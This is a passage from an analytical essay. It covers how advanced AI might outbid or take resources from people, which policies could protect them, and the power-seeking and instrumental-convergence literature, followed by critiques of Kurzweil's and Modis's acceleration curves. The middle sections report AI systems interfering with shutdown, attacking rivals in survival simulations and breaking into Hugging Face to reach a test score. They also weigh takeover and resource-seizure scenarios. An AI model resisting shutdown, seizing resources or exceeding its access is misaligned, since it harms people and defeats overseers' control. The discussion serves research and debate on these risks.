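This is a convincing answer to the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe. It also shows how little it would take to save them if the machines did care. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing food takes far more, because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them.)

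However, the comparison with Arnault assumes that people are asking for a gift. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but he can't take it from the stranger's bank account either. If people already had an enforceable right to the Earth's sunlight, machine owners would have to persuade them to sell it. The disaster Yudkowsky predicts follows from his argument only if machines can ignore such rights or people have given them up.

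Timing is another problem with the argument about space. Mines, factories and power grids are all on Earth, so machines would have to use the Earth's resources to build an industry in space. Competition could therefore be most intense before energy from space was available to relieve it.

### What could protect people from being outbid

Owners of land and energy gain when machines bid up the price of those resources. In the hectare example, a farmer who owns the land can collect $7,000 a year in rent instead of earning $200 from wheat. A tenant farmer could lose the use of the land and receive none of the rent.

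People who own their land can also find it too expensive to keep using. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent, a hectare that rents for $7,000 a year is worth about $140,000. A property tax of 1 per cent would then cost $1,400 a year, seven times the profit from wheat, and the farmer might have to sell or stop farming. Governments can avoid this by taxing farmland according to its present use.

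If machine work became more valuable, shares in AI companies would pay more, which would help shareholders afford higher energy prices. But if companies kept adding machines until the last one barely covered its costs, most of the income would go to the owners of energy and land. Shares in energy and land would then be better protection, but people without savings couldn't buy either kind of share.

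A government could instead tax the rent from land and share the money among its citizens. If it took half, the farmer would keep $3,500 from solar panels or $100 from wheat, so the land would still go to its most profitable use. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid the tax, but they can move data centres, so taxing those heavily in one country might only send them to another. Payments to citizens would also need to rise with the price of food and energy. A fixed share of the rents would help with this because it would grow as bids for land rose, while a fixed sum could become worthless.

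Governments could also reserve some resources for people, or make data centres supply their own. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers don't pay for it. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to locate alongside new power generation, and Singapore allocates data-centre capacity in rounds. These rules work less well if data centres and other customers still depend on the same turbines and gas. The IEA warns that a data centre connected directly to an existing power station can take away electricity that other customers were using.

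A permanent reserve of farmland would be stronger protection, but it would become more expensive as machine work became more valuable. If electricity sold for $100 a megawatt-hour, keeping one hectare for wheat would mean giving up $54,000 a year to protect a $700 harvest. Voters might accept that loss on enough land to feed themselves, but the pressure to make exceptions would be strong.

The simplest approach is to charge data centres more for electricity. From January 2027, Virginia will have a separate class of electricity rates for very large, steady users, with minimum charges and exit fees. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now. Higher charges can protect other customers from the cost of new equipment, but they may not reduce demand much, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs.

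A price cap protects households more directly, and PJM's cap has already kept capacity prices below what they would have been. But it can't supply the missing 5.6 per cent of reserves. If the shortage got worse, somebody would have to decide whose electricity to cut off, and that decision would depend on political power instead of money.

Titles, taxes and reserves also need courts and governments that can enforce them against the owners of machines and the machines themselves. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model in which a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has, which would make a farmer's title to a hectare worthless.

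## Why machines might take resources instead of buying them

A machine that could ignore owners and courts could take resources without outbidding anyone. There are two separate arguments that machines would come to do this. The first is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, so a machine might seek them even if its goal is harmless. The second is that if systems that gain more resources are copied more, they will become more common, whatever their designers wanted.

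### From a goal to the means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He expected such systems to try to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

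In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, a machine with a harmless goal would still seek resources, and making it more intelligent wouldn't make it kinder.

If a machine's only goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, more processors would help it produce more digits. Processors need electricity, and power stations need land and metal, so the machine would have a use for all of these. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because that would end the calculation. It would not need to enjoy power or dislike people to have these motives.

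The argument is weaker for goals that can be completed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves step by step among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies tend to have in common when the reward in each state is unknown.

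The proof depends on counting. Suppose the agent can end up permanently in state A, in state B or switched off. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of the six, so in the other four the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

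The general result applies when the possibilities that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those another action opens up. Under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards then favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible rewards. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

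These results apply to agents that choose perfectly and can see everything relevant about their situation. The result on shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They proved results about keeping options open and staying switched on, but only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

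A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of perfect choice and covers a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing an input. In May 2023, however, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the original result, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do when developers train a system.

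### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow grants that a machine's desires might be random and asks what it would then do. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

He proves that a machine with random desires, facing a single choice between two actions, is equally likely to favour either. But he also finds that it would be biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices. For example, if someone offers it a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably not take the first, which has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite.

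A bias towards more choices can work against survival. If the safe option ends a game and Russian roulette gives survivors another round, the bias favours roulette. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

That conclusion goes further than his models support. Resources matter because they improve an agent's position in later decisions, so a result about single choices has little bearing on whether machines would seek them. His examples with several steps don't include an action that resembles acquiring energy or computers, so they can't rule out a bias towards doing so. He is more convincing when he makes the more modest point that human extermination could be unlikely even if a machine were somewhat more likely to pursue it than to take up gardening.

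Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than its supporters have defended. They would have to show that many agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power would help agents with many goals or that many agents would seek some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

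In his best objection to the theorem, he imagines a region called Dreamland. An agent that enters it can never leave, but can move among a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, and therefore that people could make a dangerous machine harmless by teaching it about Dreamland. If a sensible machine would regard all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown.

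Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals much about how it will behave. A person might prefer helping an old woman across the road to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Three-quarters of the possible rearrangements of those values put a crime first, but that doesn't suggest this person is kind by luck. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training might do the same for machines. This seems right, and it means the dispute is about how well training works rather than about mathematics.

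Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Survival rarely narrows that range, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. He thinks the same reasoning gives some support to the idea that agents would acquire resources, but only if those resources are useful whatever the agent's goal.

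Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the thesis may predict nothing. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

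Tarsney sees an important exception when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. Almost any agent that weighs up outcomes in this way would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for such power, the thesis predicts much less. The risk of seizure therefore depends heavily on whether any machine could expect to win, not only on whether machines find resources useful.

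### What AI systems have done so far

In the closest laboratory example of hoarding, which Thorstad describes, researchers trained a much simpler system to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model, which can explain why this is a mistake, would do the same. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with real tools and a difficult task.

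In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested language models in a simulated world where agents had to find energy or die. The agents shared energy when it was plentiful, but when it was very scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, the share of agents that carried out an order to fetch treasure fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the route was deadly. The models may partly have been imitating the many stories and games about survival in their training data. That would make the results poor evidence of a general drive, although an agent with real tools could still do harm by imitating a fight over resources.

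The research group Palisade reported the same year that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing this once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Confusion about which instruction to follow therefore explains at least some of the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation does.

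The most serious case happened outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 in pursuit of a test score. It fits Omohundro's argument in one respect, because the system took access that nobody had offered in order to reach an ordinary goal. None of these cases shows a model building up resources for general use later, as a lasting contest with people would require.

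### Which machines spread

The second argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything. In his 1998 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec wrote that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example was South America's marsupials, most of which died out after a land bridge let in mammals from the north. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, mainly by pushing up the prices of matter, energy and space. But he also thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing robot industries. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much wider audience in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies.

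The comparison is weaker than it looks, because opossums and armadillos crossed the same land bridge in the other direction and still live in North America. More importantly, the marsupials did not design their competitors, choose which of them could breed, or hold legal title to the land.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection. There are only three, and none is specific to biology: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

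**Variation.** Companies sell many versions of their models, and customers change them further with instructions and extra training. But most of these versions come from a few base models, so they probably differ less than one would expect from their number.

The condition of inheritance is easily met, because developers can copy a model exactly and they reuse designs and data when they train the next one. But exact copies don't mutate. New traits come mainly from training, when developers look for behaviour they dislike and try to remove it. This is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, although breeders also get traits they didn't intend.

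**Differences in reproduction.** A model with more customers runs on more computers, but its developer can still shut it down if it runs only on the developer's computers. Models that anyone can download are harder to withdraw. Users can also resist a model's removal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. Hendrycks had predicted that systems people found hard to give up would last longer, and this can happen without the model planning it.

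A small calculation shows how much depends on who does the selecting. Suppose 90 per cent of AI agents never break the law, and the other 10 per cent break it when they are unlikely to get caught. If the second kind earns more, so that its numbers grow 10 per cent faster each month, it will make up half of all agents after about 23 months. But if inspectors also find and remove a tenth of the law-breakers every month, their relative growth becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share slowly shrinks. (The figures are invented.)

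Hendrycks doubts that inspection would keep up. He expects competition to push companies and armies to remove checks that slow them down, and notes that developers have already given up the transparency of older programs such as Deep Blue for better performance. If AI systems took over the design of their successors, people would also lose much of their role in selecting the traits those systems have.

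He concludes that selection favours "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, with or without intent. He says that an AI that takes someone's job is often selfish in this sense. Such systems will probably spread, but this doesn't mean that systems that steal or deceive will, because customers, courts and developers can all make theft and deception unprofitable. His argument is strongest where nobody can detect the harm, or where those who profit from it also write the rules.

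### When governments no longer need people

People could also lose their resources without any machine breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. Workers can strike and consumers can refuse to buy. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Voting may also owe much of its strength to this dependence.

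If machines did the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and use machines to keep order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. People made redundant at work could then also lose their claim on resources, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to protect a farmer's title to land, reserve land for food or keep paying out a share of the rents.

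They distinguish a milder loss, in which people might be richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces, from a worse one, in which people could no longer afford land, energy or food. State payments might prevent poverty for a while, but they would make people more dependent on the government just as it came to need them less.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious gap, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or new governments long before people lost the power to bring them about.

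The comparison with oil is also less discouraging than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. Governments also support pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and there is no evidence yet of how a state treats its people when it needs none of them.

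Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if AI systems faithfully serve their users and warn them in time, the warning may not be enough. A company that keeps people in charge could lose to one that doesn't, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals, so both could give up human control despite seeing the danger. How strong this pressure is depends on whether governments can agree on limits. The mechanism is plausible, and the milder outcome needs fewer things to go wrong than the one in which people can't afford to eat.

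### Taking or trading

Even a selfish machine would prefer to trade if fighting cost more. Suppose people own energy that is worth $100 to a machine, and they are willing to sell it for $60. Buying it leaves the machine $40 better off. The gain from taking it is $100 multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of the fight:

| Balance of power | Chance of success | Cost of fighting | Gain from taking | Gain from buying |
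|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | $30 | $20 | $40 |
| Machine stronger | 80% | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| Machine far stronger | 99% | $1 | $98 | $40 |

People could still avoid a fight by lowering their price, but they would have to accept less than $40 from the stronger machine and less than $2 from the far stronger one. So even if a large gap in power doesn't lead to violence, it can leave people almost as badly off as if they had fought and lost.

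A bargain also has to last. If machines become stronger every year, they can't easily convince people that they will keep to today's terms. People might then want to switch the machines off while they still can, and machines that expected this would have a reason to act first. The resulting conflict could leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

In their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety", the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed letting AI systems with goals of their own make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Under present law, an AI system can't own anything and its owner may delete it at any time, so a system with its own goals would have little to lose by fighting humans. If it had these rights, the two sides could start with small trades and keep the peace so that they could keep trading.

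This could work well while machines still depend on mines, power grids and factories that people run, but it would work less well once people had little left to sell. In the earlier wage example, an hour of a cook's labour saved the owners of machines only ten cents, which is a weak reason to keep a promise. Machines with property rights could also save and invest, and would then bid against people for land and energy.

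Machines might rob people even if they came to rely on the courts for their dealings with one another. Some hope that this reliance would deter them, since robbery would weaken the courts, but a group can respect property among its own members and ignore everyone else's. European settlers in North America enforced land titles against each other in court while they took the land from the people who already lived there.

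## Is technology one accelerating process? The historical curves

Some people expect a singularity because they think progress has been speeding up ever since life began. The best-known argument for this is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which treats biological evolution and technology as a single process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA gave cells a way to record successful designs, and animals with large brains and useful thumbs later evolved. Those animals made tools, and people now use computers to design better computers. On this account, better tools shorten every stage. The first cells took billions of years and the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, but the World Wide Web spread within a decade.

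Kurzweil adds a financial feedback loop. As a technology becomes cheaper, people spend more on improving it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. He agrees with critics that any one method has limits and follows an S-curve, but says that when it stalls, engineers switch to a new method and growth continues.

In 2001 he estimated the overall pace of progress was doubling every ten years. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate. (A steady doubling every decade would give just under 15,000, but he expects the doublings to speed up.) According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029. He dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold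 by merging with machines. He thinks progress will become too fast for unaided people to follow, but he doesn't think anything will become infinite.

### Computers before the microchip

Kurzweil's strongest evidence comes from computing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the period since the 1960s. Kurzweil went further back by plotting the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with the equipment for the 1890 US census. Engineers used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The time it took for the computing power that $1,000 would buy to double fell from three years in 1910–50 to two years in 1950–66, and to about one year by 2001.

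The measurements show that computing kept improving through several changes of method, but it is less certain that the improvement accelerated smoothly. In a 2007 study of computing costs over a century and a half, William Nordhaus found a sharp break around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. That looks more like the effect of one invention, the electronic computer, than of a law of steady acceleration.

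Kurzweil's mathematical model also makes the doubtful assumption that knowledge about computers grows in proportion to existing computing power multiplied by what people spend on it. Doubling the spending therefore doubles the percentage rate of improvement. But chip density kept doubling at about the same pace while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold.

He also forecast that supercomputers would match his estimate of the human brain's capacity, 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2010, and they did so in about 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity in about 2023. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and could do around 660 trillion calculations a second, even at very low precision. Allowing for inflation, that is at most a twenty-fifth of the computing power per dollar he forecast.

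The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century implies a doubling time of about 11 months by now. At the recent pace of about 1.5-fold a year for AI hardware, it is about 20 months. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper as the old way of shrinking transistors ran into difficulty, but the doublings have slowed, although his law implies they should have sped up.

### A straight line from any year

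The evidence for a single process that includes biology is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis gives an event's age and the vertical axis gives the time until the next event. Both are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The chart runs from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

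A simple example shows how easily such a line can appear. Suppose people remember one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from ten:

| Age of event | Gap to the next event | Date if someone draws the chart in 1805 | Date if someone draws it in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 9,000 years | about 8200 BC | about 8000 BC |
| 1,000 years | 900 years | 805 | 1005 |
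| 100 years | 90 years | 1705 | 1905 |
| 10 years | not yet known | 1795 | 1995 |

Each gap is 90 per cent of the event's age, so the points form a straight line in either year. No point on such a chart can lie above the diagonal, because the gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one. The points from any list that becomes sparser further back will therefore tend to run roughly along the diagonal.

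The chart's slope shows that the listed events get closer together towards the present, since a list with one event in every century would give a flat line. This could be because change sped up or because people remember recent events in more detail.

Taken literally, the line also contradicts Kurzweil's own forecast. If the gap between events is always the same fraction of their age, events come faster and faster until their rate becomes infinite in the year the chart is drawn. That is hyperbolic growth, whereas Kurzweil predicts exponential growth that becomes overwhelming in the 2040s.

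In 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that the trend implied major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart, because an axis that measures time before the present can't continue into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show past acceleration. This is a good objection to extending the line into the future, but Drum extended it only through years that had already passed.

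Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) called Drum's calculation a little unfair but said he had found the fundamental flaw. Kurzweil's title for the chart, "Countdown to Singularity", implied that the present was special.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the same point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in that year. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for any year. Kelly added that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so anyone at the end of one sees a nearly vertical rise just ahead.

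In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single moment, but argued that the same growth can matter much more at one stage than at another. When an early computer network grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. This is a fair reply about the internet because people can count computers, but the milestone chart has no similar quantity behind it.

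### Fifteen lists and one kind of memory

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. Kurzweil's chart includes the origins of the primates, the ape superfamily, the family of great apes, the genus *Homo*, the species *Homo sapiens* and finally modern humans. Each group is part of the one before, so each has to be younger. Myers pointed out that biologists can find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. A chart of those divisions, ending with the modern cow, would also seem to speed up towards the present.

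Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked convenient events. He combined 15 lists of important events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points still fell along roughly the same line.

This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on Kurzweil's personal taste, but it can't rule out a bias shared by everyone who makes such a list. All the compilers lived at about the same time and knew far more about the twentieth century than about any century of the Stone Age. A better test would compare lists written in 1750, 1850 and 1950. If each list became more crowded towards its own date, the likely explanation would be that people remember recent events better.

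The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern and was unsure whether to believe it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed the most notable events of the past 40,000 years and counted how many human lifetimes, of about 80 years each, separated them from about 2040. The first event came 512 lifetimes before that date, and each later interval was about half as long as the one before. Writing and the first high civilisations came 64 lifetimes before 2040, and book printing in China 16.

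Schmidhuber allowed an error of about 10 per cent in each date. He asked whether the pattern might come from how people remember the past, giving as much memory to the last lifetime as to the two before it, the four before those, and so on. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested that this might be why there have always been prophets who think the end is near.

### S-curves inside larger S-curves

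Kurzweil's book also uses a set of 28 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis distilled from 13 lists. Modis thinks his milestones support the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that new technologies replace old ones, but Modis counters that a series of small S-curves can itself form a larger one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until they had found them all.

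Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains. When an S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is already 15 per cent above it. A trend that is only now starting to bend should therefore grow about another sevenfold and then stop, which would be far too little for a singularity.

His objection is correct in principle, since no physical quantity can grow for ever. The difficulty is finding the ceiling before growth slows down. Several of his forecasts from 2012 are now old enough to check:

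| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Internet use had peaked at 72% of people in the United States and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union | Both are now above 90% |
| In the rest of the world it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | It reached about 60% |
| The number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off | It grew more than 30-fold by 2022 |
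| US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | It averaged about 2.5% a year to 2024, faster than in the previous 12 years |

Modis used American oil production as an example of a completed S-curve. His curve implied that yearly production would keep falling, but companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 peak. Kurzweil describes this kind of change in method.

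World population shows how much a fitted curve depends on the choice of data. Modis fitted one S-curve to the years from 1900 to 2009 and another to the past 2,000 years, and both fit their data well. The first stays below 10 billion people for the whole of this century, which looks reasonable. The second has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, give or take 75 per cent.

### Five missing milestones

Modis made a more direct test of acceleration in 2021, when he revisited his milestones for a talk. The latest was the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. On an exponential trend, the next five should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he reported that none had occurred. His S-curve instead put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

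In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, the transistor or the printing press. It came 14 years later than the exponential trend predicted, but ten years earlier than his earlier S-curve did. He then fitted a new S-curve, which puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

The missing milestones are good evidence against the exponential version of the argument, which required five milestones by 2021, at ever shorter intervals. They give little support to the S-curve. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone who included the smartphone or gene editing would get a different answer. For the 2025 study he combined 128 suggestions, 25 of which came from ChatGPT, although he checked and edited them.

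His measure of "complexity" also repeats the milestone chart in another form. He defines an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next event, and assumes that all the major milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore just one divided by the time until the next. A bias in people's memory would affect this measure in the same way as the chart.

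Modis takes that possibility seriously. He recalls being told that he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wondering whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He thinks the greatest events are not forgotten, and adds that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. That reduces the problem of forgotten events, but six points are few for a forecast that runs to 2050.

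The new forecast makes a clear prediction that the next milestone as important as AI will come 27 to 29 years after 2023. If one arrived in 2030, the gap would be only seven years, and the complexity Modis assigns to AI would be about four times what his curve allows. Given how quickly AI has improved since 2023, a gap of more than 25 years looks doubtful, though people may count everything AI helps to invent as part of the same milestone.

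Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind about AI for a different reason. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he said that the books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec mixed good ideas and rubbish so thoroughly that it was hard to tell them apart. In 2023 he told an interviewer that recent progress in AI had undermined his core beliefs. He had thought that machines as clever as people were perhaps centuries away, and now feared that they would soon surpass humanity.

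The ability of language models persuaded him. His change of mind is a reason to take Kurzweil's date of 2029 more seriously than most experts did in 2007. But it doesn't support the idea that the same law governs cells, wheels and computers, because the date could be right even if that idea is wrong.

### One rate or thousands

Researchers have found that different technologies improve at different rates and do not speed up together. If technology were one process with one pace, we would expect the rates to be similar, or at least to rise together.

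Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. Many fell exponentially, but at very different rates. Solar panels had become about 10 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, while coal cost about as much, after inflation, as it had in the 1890s. The cost of transistors fell by 40 per cent a year for decades, halving about every 16 months. At 10 per cent a year, a cost takes six and a half years to halve, and at 2 per cent it takes 34.

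A larger study by Singh, Triulzi and Magee in 2021 used patents to estimate the pace of improvement in 1,757 fields that cover almost all patented technology. The estimates ranged from about 2 per cent a year to more than 200 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the fields were improving by less than 25 per cent a year, and the fast ones were mostly in computing and communications. Kurzweil's examples come largely from this fast minority. He says that the law applies to all technology but is easiest to measure in information technologies. It is easier to measure there partly because it fits those technologies best.

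The rate for a single technology can also change a lot. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from around $10 million in 2007 to just over $1,000 in late 2015, much faster than the cost of computing, but had only fallen to about $500 by 2022. The price of solar panels, by contrast, fell faster than its older trend between 2013 and 2024, by roughly 16 per cent a year. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Concorde was the new method that should have started the next curve, but airlines retired it in 2003.

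Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well several formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good, because production usually grew exponentially. Progress that seems to depend on time may therefore depend on demand. If Wright's law is right, progress requires people to keep building and buying more of a technology, and it would slow down if they stopped.

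All of this is consistent with the view that AI in particular will accelerate. But a singularity that extended to mining, construction and farming would require those fields to improve much faster than they ever have, and the history of computing is a poor guide to whether they would.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Population gives a better test of long-run acceleration than milestones do, because people can be counted, at least roughly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbolic formula to about two dozen estimates covering 2,000 years:

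population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left before the final date halves. The formula was serious, but the exact day on which it became infinite, von Foerster's 115th birthday, was clearly a joke, since the margin of error was more than five years either way. Von Foerster and his two co-authors argued that people, unlike animals that compete for a fixed supply of food, can communicate and cooperate to get more out of nature, so a larger population would grow by a higher percentage.

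| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For more than 30 years after the article appeared, the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. It fell below the prediction only in the mid-1990s, after decades of slowing growth. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1 per cent. As countries became richer, more children survived, women gained access to education and contraception, and parents chose to have smaller families.

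The feedback loop ended because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, not because the Earth ran out of food or space. Nothing in 2,000 years of data suggested this would happen. A formula can therefore fit history very well, and keep working for decades, after the process behind it has started to change.

### Larger economies and faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why the hyperbolic pattern had lasted so long. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it, so twice as many people should produce about twice as many useful ideas. For most of history, better techniques led to more people instead of richer ones, because the population grew until food was scarce again. Together, these assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Kremer found that this fitted population estimates fairly well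 from a million BC until the twentieth century.

He also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, the rising sea cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The order fits this prediction, but there are only five cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that farmers could domesticate.

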